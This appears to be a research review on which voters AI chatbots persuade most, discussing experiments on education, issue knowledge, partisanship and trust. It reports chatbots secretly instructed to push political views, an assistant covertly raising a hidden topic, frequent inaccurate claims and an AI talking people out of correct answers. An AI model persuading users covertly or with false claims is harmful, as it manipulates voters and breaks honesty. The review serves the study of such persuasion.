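The distinction between receiving and accepting is still useful for studying chatbots. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, reception was low because the assistant raised its hidden topic in only about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers also expect that most people who bring up politics with a chatbot are politically engaged, and the attitudes of such people tend to be hardest to change. If so, a chatbot that waits for political questions will mostly reach people like those in the bottom row of the table.

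### Careful and casual thinkers

A second theory concerns how carefully people think about a message's arguments once they receive it, which *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) calls "elaboration." Careful thought requires both motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the subject affects them personally or when they score high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person likes effortful thinking. Their ability depends on knowledge of the subject and freedom from distraction.

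People who think carefully about a message judge it mainly by the quality of its arguments. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion. People who don't think much about the message take the peripheral route, relying on cues such as an expert source or the number of arguments. Most people fall somewhere in between, and the same person may study a tax proposal closely but hardly think about a judicial election.

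The theory predicts that whether careful thinkers are easier or harder to persuade depends on the strength of the argument. Suppose a strong argument moves careful thinkers by 8 points and casual thinkers by 5, while a weak argument moves them by 1 and 4. Researchers who tested only strong arguments would conclude that careful thinkers are easier to persuade, and those who tested only weak arguments would conclude the opposite. If they tested both and averaged the results, they would find no difference, because each group would move by an average of 4.5 points. Careful thought can also be biased, because people may use it to find objections to a view they already dislike.

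The theory also predicts that changes produced by careful thought last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and are more likely to affect behaviour. A casual thinker might move further than a careful one during a conversation but keep less of the change by election day. Researchers can detect this only with follow-up surveys large enough to compare the two groups.

This theory bears on whether chatbots' many factual claims persuade people by their content or simply by their number. An experiment could test this by varying the number and quality of arguments independently and comparing people with high and low need for cognition.

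Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, accepts that people can argue against a message but doubts they often do so in politics. In a 2008 survey, the best-informed Americans were the most likely to follow their party's line on subjects as unrelated as abortion and taxes. Zaller suspects they were copying party leaders, though he acknowledges they could have reasoned their way to those positions. He also cites Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when choosing whom to vote for. The people whose survey answers change most may therefore not be the most likely to change their votes.

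### Similar movement in different groups

Coppock (2021), in a draft of his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that groups usually differ little in how far a message moves them, although both theories suggest that some should move much further than others. He concludes from many survey experiments about policy that young and old, more and less educated, and Democrats and Republicans all move in the direction of a message by about the same amount.

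The strong form of this claim is that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock says a large enough experiment can easily disprove this, but that a difference such as a 3-point effect among Democrats and a 5-point effect among Republicans rarely matters politically. The weak form is that messages do not cause backlash, in which one group moves towards the message and another moves away from it. None of the experiments in the book found backlash.

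In one experiment, some people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat tax, while a control group read nothing. Both groups rated their support for a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Sample | Effect on Republicans (standard error) | Effect on Democrats (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 860 paid online participants | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.54 (0.15) |
| 518 policy professionals | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.20) |

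Coppock calls these results clear evidence for his thesis. They count against backlash, but they fit less well with the idea that different groups move equally. Among the online participants, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, and the gap of 0.59 points is more than twice its standard error of 0.25. After ten days, Republicans had kept 80% of their change and Democrats 58%, so the relative gap had grown.

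Coppock's thesis also does not cover group cues, which he distinguishes from persuasive information. For example, learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support for it among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. He does not claim that such cues move everyone the same way. A message about a presidential candidate nearly always includes a party cue, so the thesis is a better guide to ballot measures than to general elections.

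Even if every group were equally easy to persuade, a campaign would still move some groups more than others. If the chance of acceptance in the awareness table were 0.5 in every row, the chances of changing in ordinary life would be 0.10, 0.25 and 0.45. The most aware voters would be the most likely to change, simply because they receive more messages.

### Markers and causes

Because researchers can't randomise who went to university, a chatbot experiment that finds a smaller effect on graduates doesn't show that education caused the difference, even if the difference is real. Graduates may also be richer, more interested in politics or more familiar with AI. In an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) similarly says that party may be only a marker for the unobserved reasons why people respond differently.

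Comparing graduates with non-graduates can show whether education predicts how easily people are persuaded, but it can't establish that education causes the difference. A campaign choosing whom to text needs only a reliable predictor, while a government that hopes to protect voters through education needs to know the cause.

Researchers also have to measure the characteristic before the conversation, because the conversation may change it. For example, a persuasive chatbot may increase people's trust in AI. If researchers ask about trust only afterwards, they may wrongly conclude that people who already trusted AI were easier to persuade.

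### When the scale runs out

Some people appear hard to persuade because their first answer is already at the top of the scale. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, more than half of Trump's supporters had already put their chance of voting at 100 out of 100. Among supporters who started below 100, those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated their chance of voting 4.0 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. Among supporters who started at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. Their ratings could only stay the same or fall, so the smaller difference doesn't show that the chatbot had less influence on their enthusiasm.

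It can be difficult to tell which group moved more, because the answer can depend on how researchers measure the change. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 30% to 81% among Democrats and from 88% to 98% among Republicans, according to Coppock's 2019 draft. Democrats gained about five times as many percentage points, but Republicans gained a larger share of the points available to them (10 of 12, or 83%, compared with 51 of 70, or 73%). Researchers can reduce the problem by using scales with more room at the ends, or by comparing people who started at the same point.

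### Why differences between groups need huge samples

An experiment large enough to show that a chatbot persuades voters is usually far too small to show which voters it persuades most. Gelman (2018) explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, where an interaction is the difference between the effects in two groups.

Suppose a message raises Rivera's rating by 5 points among non-graduates and 3 points among graduates, and each group makes up half the sample. The average effect is 4 points and the difference between the groups is 2, half as large. With N participants and a standard deviation of σ, the two estimates have these standard errors:

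- Average effect, which compares two groups of N/2 people: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N
- Difference between effects, which compares four groups of N/4 people: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The difference is half as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, so it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the difference as reliably as the average effect takes 4², or 16, times as many people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, an 80% chance of detecting the average effect requires 1,764 people, and the same chance of detecting the difference requires 28,224.

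With only 1,764 people, the study would have about a 10% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A significant result would also be misleading, because only an unusually large estimate would reach significance. The average significant estimate would be about 7 points, more than three times the true difference of 2 points.

The factor of 16 depends on how much the effect differs between the two groups. Gelman's 2023 follow-up shows that it falls to 4 if the difference is as large as the average effect, as with effects of 6 and 2 points. It falls to 1 if the message works on only one group, as with effects of 8 and 0. But a study needs more people if the groups are unequal in size. If graduates were a tenth of the sample instead of half, it would need about 2.8 times as many.

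By the same arithmetic, the chatbot experiments could reliably detect only large differences between groups of voters. In the American election experiment, the 2.9-point gap between the chatbots had a standard error of 0.44. If the sample were split into two equal groups, the difference in effect between them would have a standard error of about 0.88, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least 2.5 points, nearly as large as the overall effect. For the standard chatbots in Canada, the difference would have to be at least about 7 points, compared with an overall effect of 10.

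### Chance findings

To tell whether one group is easier to persuade than another, researchers need to test whether the difference between the two effects is statistically significant. Researchers sometimes conclude instead that the groups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other, which Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists as a common mistake. Among the policy professionals in the flat-tax experiment, the effect was significant for Republicans and not for Democrats, but the gap between the two effects was 0.23 points with a standard error of 0.32, which could easily be chance. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion had nearly three times as large an effect on people who trusted the platform as on those who didn't (0.060 and 0.021 standard deviations), but that difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.38).

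Testing many characteristics makes false findings more likely. Lin and colleagues had data on 19 for each Canadian participant, including age, income, belief in God and everyday use of AI. Even if none of these affected how easily people were persuaded, 19 independent tests would have a 62% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. Researchers can guard against this by naming in advance the few characteristics they will test, correcting for the number of tests, or repeating the analysis on new participants.

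In a very large experiment, even a trivial difference between groups of voters can be statistically significant. The size of the difference and its confidence interval are therefore more useful than whether it is statistically significant.

### What a causal forest does

Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of characteristics. A chatbot might have an unusually large effect on young people who trust AI, but not on young people in general or on everyone who trusts AI. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches for such patterns.

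The program first builds a decision tree. It splits participants into two groups, such as under and over 45, choosing the split that makes the treatment effects in the two groups differ most. It then splits each group again, perhaps by trust in AI among the younger participants and by income among the older ones, and continues until the groups are small. Chance heavily influences any one tree, so the program builds many trees from different random parts of the sample and averages their results. This gives a predicted treatment effect for a person with any combination of the characteristics.

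A program that searches for differences will find some even in random data. Lin and colleagues therefore built their forests with one part of the data and estimated the effects on participants they had held back. They ranked characteristics by how often the trees used them, weighting early and late divisions differently. Trust in AI ranked first in Canada, and age ranked first in Poland. The researchers then varied one characteristic at a time while holding the others at their median.

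Lin and colleagues labelled these analyses exploratory because they had not planned them in advance. The rankings may also be unstable. If younger people trust AI more, dividing participants by age or by trust can give a tree similar groups, so a small change in the data could change which of the two comes first. A forest also can't make up for a small sample. Only 766 Canadians talked to the standard chatbots, and holding some of them back left fewer for each step. A much stronger test would be a new experiment that named trust or age in advance and recruited enough people to compare the groups.

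## Do education, political knowledge and careful thinking protect a voter?

The AI experiments provide little evidence that people with less schooling are especially easy to persuade, though few researchers have tested this well. Knowledge of the particular subject under discussion seems to offer some protection. In one set of experiments, students who enjoy thinking also changed their answers slightly less often.

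Education, political knowledge and careful thinking are related, but a voter can have one without the others. A plumber who left school at 16 may know more about housing policy than a chemistry graduate, and either of them may or may not enjoy working through an argument. A difference on one of these characteristics is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

### Education

In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded people's education and used it to personalise the chatbots' arguments. They did not report separate effects for people with more and less education, though a study of that size could probably detect a difference of 1 or 2 points between graduates and everyone else.

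The participants did not match the British population, so the researchers adjusted the results to match the 2021 census on age, sex and education by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. The key results hardly changed. This is some evidence that education does not make an enormous difference to how easily people are persuaded, because if it did, the average should have moved.

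A check like this can still miss a sizeable difference between graduates and non-graduates. Suppose 60% of a sample are graduates, compared with 35% of the population, and a chatbot moves graduates by 8 points and non-graduates by 11. The average effect is 9.2 points in the sample and just under 10 after reweighting. Most readers would call those results the same, even though the effect on non-graduates is more than a third larger.

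Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalising a chatbot's arguments. In two of them, the chatbot had information on each person's education and political knowledge, among other things, but no method added as much as 1 point to the effect. This suggests that graduates and non-graduates don't need very different arguments, though one group may still be easier to persuade. If every argument moved non-graduates twice as far as graduates, for example, the same argument would work best on both groups, and information about who had a degree would not make the chatbot more persuasive.

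Lin and colleagues used causal forests to predict which voters moved furthest, and included education, political interest and political involvement among the possible predictors. Trust in AI ranked first in Canada, and age ranked first in Poland. This counts against the idea that education is the main thing separating persuadable voters from the rest, but the ranking may slightly understate education's importance. It counts how often the forests split people on each characteristic, and a forest can split people by age at dozens of points, whereas surveys usually record education in only a handful of levels.

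The experiments may also have left out some of the people the popular picture describes. Participants in the 2025 British study had to pass a short writing test before taking part. The later contests between AI and human persuaders excluded people who failed a similar check on whether they were engaging with the task. Both rules make sense in a study of written conversation, but they probably removed some people who struggle to read and write.

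Those people might be easier to persuade because they have fewer counterarguments ready, or harder to persuade in writing because they take in less of what the chatbot writes. The AI in the contests wrote nearly 300 words at a time. Among people who did pass the test, the same two tendencies could partly cancel out, which would make education look unimportant even if it affected both tendencies.

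### Interest in politics

People who follow politics closely may be harder to persuade because they have heard more of the arguments. Aldahoul and colleagues planned in advance to test this in their experiment on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. They looked at people's interest in politics and the range of news they used, and ran separate tests for models that talked naturally and models secretly told to argue for one side.

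The range of news people used made no detectable difference. People with more interest in politics seemed to move further towards the model's side than others when the models talked naturally (an odds ratio of 1.23, where 1 means no difference), but less far than others when the models had instructions to argue (0.76). Each result was just statistically significant on its own (p = 0.038 and p = 0.049), but neither was after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

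Chance is the simplest explanation for two weak results with opposite signs, but both could plausibly be real. People who like politics might enjoy an apparently neutral discussion and pick up ideas from it, but resist when the chatbot tries to persuade them. The experiment divided 1,523 participants among several kinds of conversation, which left too few in each to distinguish between these explanations. It could also have missed a moderate effect of political interest in either direction.

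Following election news closely also made no clear difference to how long persuasion lasted in the American election experiment. But both experiments had every participant talk to a chatbot, so they don't measure how interest in politics affects who sees a persuasive message.

### Knowledge of the issue

The result for knowledge is clearer and comes from the contests between AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much participants knew about an issue before they discussed it. AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 percentage points (pp) among people who knew less and 5.4 pp among people who knew more. Of the 14 participant characteristics the researchers tested, only issue knowledge and starting attitude made a significant difference to AI's lead after correction for the number of tests.

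These figures measure the gap between two kinds of persuader, and very different effects can produce the same gap, so they don't prove that AI persuades well-informed people less. The table illustrates this with invented effects. In every row, AI leads by 7.0 points among the less informed and 5.4 among the better informed.

| Possible pattern | AI, less informed | Humans, less informed | AI, better informed | Humans, better informed |
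|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI moves the better informed less | 15 | 8 | 11 | 5.6 |
| AI moves both groups equally | 13 | 6 | 13 | 7.6 |
| AI moves the better informed more | 12 | 5 | 14 | 8.6 |

The first row is the most natural guess, because people who already know a subject have less to learn from a chatbot. It would also fit the researchers' explanation that AI persuades better than people because it makes about 37 factual claims in a conversation. If they're right, AI's lead should shrink with someone who has heard many of those claims before. But the lead could also shrink because human debaters, who can type only 54 words at a time, do better with a partner who needs no background explained.

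Whichever row is closest to the truth, AI was more than 5 points better than humans at persuading better-informed people. Knowledge made a much smaller difference of 1.6 points.

Knowledge should help most when a chatbot gets its facts wrong, since a voter needs to know something about a subject to notice the errors. Most participants in the contests apparently did not notice them. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, so a voter can't treat feeling well informed as a sign that the information was accurate.

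### When people know the right answer

The protection that knowledge gives people in politics is hard to measure because many political questions have no agreed answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided that problem by using questions with agreed answers. People answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting.

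Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, and answered them again. The researchers had told the AI which answer to argue for, and that answer was sometimes wrong. The table shows how often the AI changed people's minds when it disagreed with their first answer. The figures are estimates from a statistical model of 677 such conversations from four experiments.

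| First answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

Confidence made people more resistant to the AI mainly when their first answer was right. Going from 50% to 90% confidence cut the AI's success rate by 22 percentage points when the first answer was right, but by only 6 points when it was wrong, a drop not statistically distinguishable from zero. A voter would want this kind of protection, because it worked mainly against false answers and left people open to correction. But it was limited, since the AI still talked people out of a right answer about 60% of the time when they were 90% sure of it.

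The researchers had not planned this analysis. They also couldn't assign people to be confident, so the people who were sure of a right answer may have differed in other ways from those who guessed it. But the most likely difference is that the confident people knew why the answer was right, which is part of knowing it.

General expertise did not offer the same protection. Students in the first three experiments rated their own expertise in the subjects of the questions, and these ratings did not predict resistance in any of the experiments. Part of the reason may be that Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong. In a trial run, 90 students scored 47% on average, slightly worse than chance. Someone who did well in physics at school may be no better prepared than anyone else for a counterintuitive question.

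The same pattern appeared in 2020, when campaign messages moved voters less on Trump than on Biden. Those voters were not experts in politics, but they already knew Trump well. In both cases, knowing the specific subject seems to have helped. If so, a well-educated voter may be as easy to move as anyone else in a race they know little about.

People could also win some of these arguments with a short calculation, which voters can rarely do. When the AI had to defend day 5 as the answer to the sourdough question, it gave up in 54% of conversations. Anyone who works backwards from day 10 can see that the starter was half the size one day earlier, which is hard to argue against coherently. On 11 of the 30 questions, the AI never gave up. Most political disputes are probably more like those 11, because no short calculation can show whether a candidate would govern well.

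### People who enjoy thinking

Jones and colleagues also asked whether some kinds of people resist persuasion better than others. In the first three experiments, students filled in a ten-part questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. One part measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. For each standard deviation higher that students scored on this part, the AI changed their answers 3.9 percentage points less often.

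A student one standard deviation above average in enjoyment of thinking ranks above about five in six of the others. If the AI changes the average student's answer 70 times out of 100, it would change this student's about 66 times. The difference is real but modest. This study measured how often people changed an answer, so its result can't be compared directly with those of the political studies, which measure how many points an attitude moves.

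The statistical evidence is borderline. After correction for the number of tests, the result for changed answers just misses the usual threshold (p = 0.054). In a related result that passes it (p = 0.009), students' confidence moved 3.6 points less towards the AI's answer for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition. Within each experiment, the questionnaire as a whole was only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion, so the pattern depends on combining the three experiments.

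The timing of the questionnaire is a bigger weakness. Students filled it in after their conversations with the AI. Some had just learned that they had given up several right answers, which may have made them feel less like people who enjoy hard thinking. In that case, being persuaded would lower the score, and the association would appear even if need for cognition protected nobody.

The students were also all at university, unlike voters in general, so the result can't show whether a taste for thinking makes up for a lack of education, or whether education adds anything to it. For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited a wider range of American adults but left out the questionnaire.

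Resisting an AI is not always wise. In these experiments the AI was often right, and a student who kept a wrong answer counted as resistant, just like one who kept a right answer. The estimate for need for cognition combines both kinds of conversation, so it doesn't show that students who like thinking ended up with more right answers.

Enjoying thinking is also different from being good at it. Psychologists test the skill with measures of cognitive reflection, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer, like the one about the sourdough starter. Someone who enjoys thinking may still give the tempting answer, day 5. The students' need for cognition scores don't show whether people who habitually check their first thought would be harder for a chatbot to persuade.

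Even a careful listener needs to notice a flaw in a false argument to reject it. In the fourth experiment, some participants discussed the questions with another person instead of an AI. On the last question, where people started out about 90% confident on average, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for a right answer and 33% when they argued for a wrong one. For the AI, the figures were 78% and 63%. The gap between right and wrong answers was not significantly smaller for the AI than for people, but the AI did about as well arguing for a wrong answer as people did arguing for a right one. People are used to false claims that come with clumsy arguments, and a chatbot's false claims may lack that warning sign.

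The result could be weaker or even reversed in politics. Psychologists' theory of careful and casual thinkers predicts that good arguments will persuade people who weigh them closely more than people who don't. The most persuasive chatbots in the 2025 British study relied on facts and evidence. About 30% of their claims were inaccurate, but a voter who enjoys evidence and can't check every claim might still be persuaded more than one who stops reading after the first paragraph.

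### Prompting people to think harder

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing how much people think about a message, instead of comparing people who differ in how much they like thinking. Argyle and colleagues tried this in their 2024 experiments on immigration and on political topics in schools. Besides the single messages, generic or tailored, they tested two kinds of six-turn conversation with GPT-4. The chatbot argued directly in one, and in the other it used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that leads people to find their own reasons to change.

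Neither conversation was clearly more persuasive than a generic message, in experiments large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. The researchers had expected both conversations to persuade more than a single message, because having to reply should make people think more about the subject. They expected the interview to persuade most, because people who produce the reasons themselves have no outside argument to resist.

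In the interviews, the chatbot offered no new information or arguments and worked only with what people brought to the conversation, so this was a fairly direct attempt to persuade people through their own thinking. The result gives no sign that prompting people to think made them much harder or much easier to persuade.

However, a person can take part in a conversation and answer six questions without thinking hard. Extra thought could also have led some people to convince themselves, while reminding others why they disagreed. Conversations did persuade more than messages in the later British experiments, but they also took longer, so more thought is only one possible reason.

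## Are opponents, supporters or undecided voters easiest to move?

Besides knowledge of the issue, only people's initial opinion of the proposal clearly changed AI's lead over human persuaders. In the contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead was 8.7 percentage points among fairly unfavourable participants (the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 points among fairly favourable ones (the 75th percentile).

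Several other experiments show a similar pattern. Chatbots change opponents' attitudes more than supporters', but they have more success getting supporters to act. Researchers know least about undecided voters.

### Changing opponents' minds

In the American election experiment, a pro-Harris chatbot that discussed policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on the 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards Trump, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Cornell University's account of the research (Waldron, 2026). In Canada and Poland, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points.

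Waldron also reports that the most persuasive chatbot in the 2025 British study moved opponents of its position by 25 percentage points, compared with an estimated 15.9 points for all participants.

In the contests between AI and human persuaders, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. AI's lead averaged 16.5 percentage points (interval 12.9 to 20.1).

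The 48% counts everyone who crossed the midpoint of the scale as a convert, whether they moved from 49 to 51 or from 10 to 90. Some of them would have crossed without any persuasion, because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. AI's lead over humans is more reliable than the 48%, because participants were randomly assigned to talk to one or the other.

### Getting supporters to act

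Lin and colleagues also asked people to rate their chance of voting out of 100. The table shows how much higher each candidate's supporters rated it after talking to their own candidate's chatbot than after talking to the rival's. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard chatbots.

| Supporters of | Difference in stated chance of voting (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Trump | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) |
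| Harris | 2.1 (1.1 to 3.1) |
| Carney | 0.5 (−1.7 to 2.7) |
| Poilievre | 1.6 (−0.9 to 4.0) |
| Trzaskowski | 4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |
| Nawrocki | −2.0 (−6.1 to 2.0) |

In the United States, the increase came mostly from supporters who weren't already certain to vote. The difference was 5.2 points among Harris supporters who had put their chance of voting below 100, compared with 0.5 points among those who had put it at 100. Trump supporters showed the same pattern.

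The Canadian results are harder to interpret. Less certain supporters of both candidates gave higher answers after talking to their own candidate's chatbot (by 5.6 points for Poilievre's supporters), but the comparison with the rival chatbot showed no detectable effect. Low answers tend to rise when a question is repeated, even without persuasion. Discussing the election with either chatbot may also have made people keener to vote, and comparing the two chatbots would not show that.

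The Polish result for Trzaskowski may be a fluke. His supporters became no more likely to say they would vote after talking to the three altered versions of his chatbot (estimates ranged from −1.6 to 0.9 points). Two of those versions changed people's preference between the candidates about as much as the standard one did, so it is unclear why only the standard one would have raised intended turnout.

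In the American experiment, conversations increased stated votes for the candidate the chatbot supported by similar amounts among that candidate's opponents and supporters. Lin and colleagues suggest that some opponents changed their preference, while some supporters who might have stayed at home decided to vote. Even if the numbers are equal, the opponents help a campaign more, because each switch adds a vote for its candidate and takes one from the rival.

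*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports a similar split in its petition experiments, where non-supporters accounted for most of the change in attitudes and supporters supplied most of the extra signatures. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They checked whether supporters' attitudes had changed less only because their first answers were near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the split.

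A lack of room on the scale couldn't explain the petition signatures, because non-supporters were as free to sign as supporters. A more likely reason is that asking people to sign a petition only works if they agree with it, and seven minutes of conversation brought few opponents to agree.

### Why opponents may only look easier to move

Opponents have more room to move towards a chatbot's candidate, because most supporters in the American experiment started at or near the end of the scale.

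Regression to the mean, the drift of extreme answers back towards the middle, can exaggerate the difference further. It moves opponents towards the chatbot's candidate, which looks like persuasion, but moves supporters away, which cancels out some of the persuasion. The table shows an invented case in which a chatbot has the same effect on both groups.

| Group | Real effect of the chatbot | Drift towards the middle | Measured change towards its candidate |
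|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Supporters | 5 | −5 | 0 |

These invented results resemble those from Canada and Poland, where opponents moved about 10 points and the average change among all participants was about 5. The real drift may have been smaller than in the table, but one result from Poland suggests it wasn't trivial. Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points away from him after talking to a chatbot that argued for him without using facts. Unless the chatbot put off his own voters, this probably happened because many of them had started near the end of the scale.

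The candidate experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference is real. Comparing Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot with those who talked to the anti-Trump one removes the drift, which affects both groups equally. But that comparison combines the two chatbots' effects, so it can't show which moved people more.

Two other studies provide better evidence. In one, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among unfavourable participants. Drift can't explain this, since it should affect people equally whether they talk to AI or a human. The petition experiments had a control group that discussed a neutral topic. Both studies found larger effects on the attitudes of people who did not already agree, so at least part of the pattern seems to be real. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that some of the difference they found may arise because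 these people had more room to move on the scale.

New information could explain some of the rest. Supporters have probably heard most of the case for their own candidate, while opponents may have heard little of it or only a hostile version. This would fit the evidence that chatbots persuade less when they can't use facts. It would also mean that participants in the election experiments were harder to persuade because they discussed the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers acknowledge that people may already have heard nearly everything about their top issue, and suggest assigning topics at random.

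### When both sides hear the opposing case

In the eight-week experiment on universal basic income (UBI), the chatbot argued against UBI with its supporters and for it with its opponents. One open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations (SD) and opponents by only 0.22, which shows that people on one side of an issue can be easier to move than people on the other. This doesn't contradict the results above, because both groups heard a case they disagreed with, so the experiment can't show whether hostile messages work better than friendly ones.

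Room on the scale probably doesn't explain the 0.20 SD gap between supporters and opponents, because a strong supporter can move down a five-point scale as far as a strong opponent can move up it. Drift probably doesn't explain it either, because Velez and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked about autumn. Chance is also unlikely, since the gap is roughly three times its standard error, assuming supporters and opponents were as common in this part of the experiment as in the hidden-persuasion group. However, the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance.

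Supporters of a guaranteed income may have thought little about its cost, so the chatbot could tell them something new. Opponents may object on principle to paying people who don't work, which estimates of costs or benefits would not address. The experiment did not test either explanation.

Hidden persuasion showed the reverse pattern, with an effect of 0.057 SD on opponents and 0.022 SD on supporters. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. It could also have arisen because the assistant raised UBI more often with opponents. Over the eight weeks, people assigned to hear arguments for UBI averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those assigned to hear arguments against it.

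In Massachusetts, by contrast, strong opponents of legalising psychedelics appeared to move further than strong supporters, though the difference may be due to chance. Supporters of a policy change are therefore probably not easier or harder to persuade in general than its opponents. The quality of the arguments available to each side may matter more.

Familiarity may explain why Trump voters moved further than Harris voters. The pro-Harris chatbot was arguing for the less familiar candidate, so it probably had more new things to say. There was also a difference in the randomised comparison, where the two chatbots' effects were about 3.7 points apart among people who started one standard deviation closer to Trump than average, compared with 2.1 points among people one standard deviation closer to Harris. But Trump voters might have been easier to move for some other reason, and Lin and colleagues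 found no statistically significant difference of this kind in Canada or Poland.

### Do people resist facts they dislike?

Many psychologists and political scientists argue that people engage in motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether it supports what they already want to believe. A strong version of the theory predicts that unwelcome facts will have little or no effect. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers call their results "starkly inconsistent" with such theories, because chatbots moved opponents, and moved them much less when they couldn't use facts.

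That is good evidence against the strong version, especially in Canada and Poland. A weaker version could still be true. Suppose an argument would move an open-minded voter by 12 points but a partisan by only 6, because the partisan discounts half of it. Researchers would correctly find that facts persuade partisans, but they would miss the discount. To measure it, they would need to compare people who have the same knowledge and whose views could shift equally far, but who differ in whether they want the argument to be true.

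People who already know a candidate well may weigh new facts fairly and still change their views little, so the small American effects aren't evidence of motivated reasoning either.

People may also protect their views by avoiding the other side's arguments, which is harder to do in a paid experiment. Opponents who do this would be hard to persuade in an election, even if their views shifted a lot in a survey.

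None of the average effects on opponents reported here was a backfire effect, in which a message pushes people further from its position. In Massachusetts, strong opponents and strong supporters both moved towards the view they had rejected, and so did supporters and opponents of UBI.

The closest thing to an exception is the 3.3-point fall among Nawrocki's supporters. Lin and colleagues write that the pro-Nawrocki chatbot caused it, but they measured the fall by comparing answers before and after the conversation. Their regression suggests that people who leaned towards Nawrocki ended up about 2 points closer to him after talking to that chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trzaskowski one. That estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't suggest that the pro-Nawrocki chatbot reduced their support for him.

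Group averages can hide individuals who moved the other way. GPT-3's vitriolic arguments did make people more extreme, so backfire seems possible but uncommon with the courteous style most of these chatbots used.

### Undecided voters and weak partisans

"Undecided" can describe several kinds of voter. Some can't choose between two candidates they know well, some have barely heard of either, and some have a favourite but may not vote. These groups may respond quite differently to a chatbot, but the reports on the election experiments include no separate results for any of them.

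The American experiment included 369 independents, but its turnout analysis classed all 2,306 participants as either Harris supporters (1,259) or Trump supporters (1,047). The Canadian and Polish analyses also placed everyone on one side or the other. A "supporter" in these results may therefore have only a slight preference.

A separate estimate for the independents would not have been very informative. If their answers varied as much as everyone else's, the experiment could reliably have detected only a difference of at least 3.4 points between independents and partisans, which is larger than the 2.9-point effect itself. Testing whether chatbots affect independents 50% more than partisans would take about 3,300 people in each group.

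There is more evidence about people in the middle on policy questions. In Massachusetts, the 193 participants who started between the two extremes moved by about 11 points per chatbot, less than the strong opponents and more than the strong supporters. On a related question about legalising psychedelics, the middle group moved by 8 points, the opponents by 17 and the supporters by 5. People in the middle were not clearly the easiest to persuade, though the group included people who started at 25 or 75 and so already had a fairly clear view.

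The UBI experiment suggests that people with weaker views may be slightly easier to move. The open conversation had, if anything, a smaller effect on people whose first answers were further from the midpoint. These people had more room to move towards the chatbot's side, so the strength of their views may have held them back. But Velez and colleagues warn that this result depends on how they analyse the data, and the pattern did not appear with hidden persuasion. Few participants were truly neutral, with 99 in the hidden-persuasion group and probably fewer than 50 in the open-conversation group.

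The peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports that people who were less involved in politics moved further across the election experiments, though the chatbots also affected highly involved people. Weak partisans are probably less involved on average, so they may be somewhat easier to persuade than strong ones. This evidence is indirect because involvement isn't the same as attachment to a party, and the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance.

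Undecided voters could account for many of the votes that chatbots change, even if their attitudes shift no more than anyone else's, because a smaller shift is enough to change how they vote. In the American experiment, a large share of participants started at exactly 0 or 100 on the scale, so few were close enough to the middle for a small shift to change their vote.

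## Do trust in AI, age and warnings change how far people are moved?

How far a voter moves may also depend on their trust in AI and their age. In Lin and colleagues' causal forests, the best predictor in Canada was trust in AI, and people who generally trusted it moved further towards the chatbot's candidate. In Poland the best predictor was age, and older people moved less.

These exploratory results can't show that trust or youth makes people easier to persuade. Experiments that made a randomly chosen group more suspicious provide better evidence. Several warnings reduced persuasion by a quarter to a half, while labels naming AI as the author made little difference.

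### Trust and age as predictors

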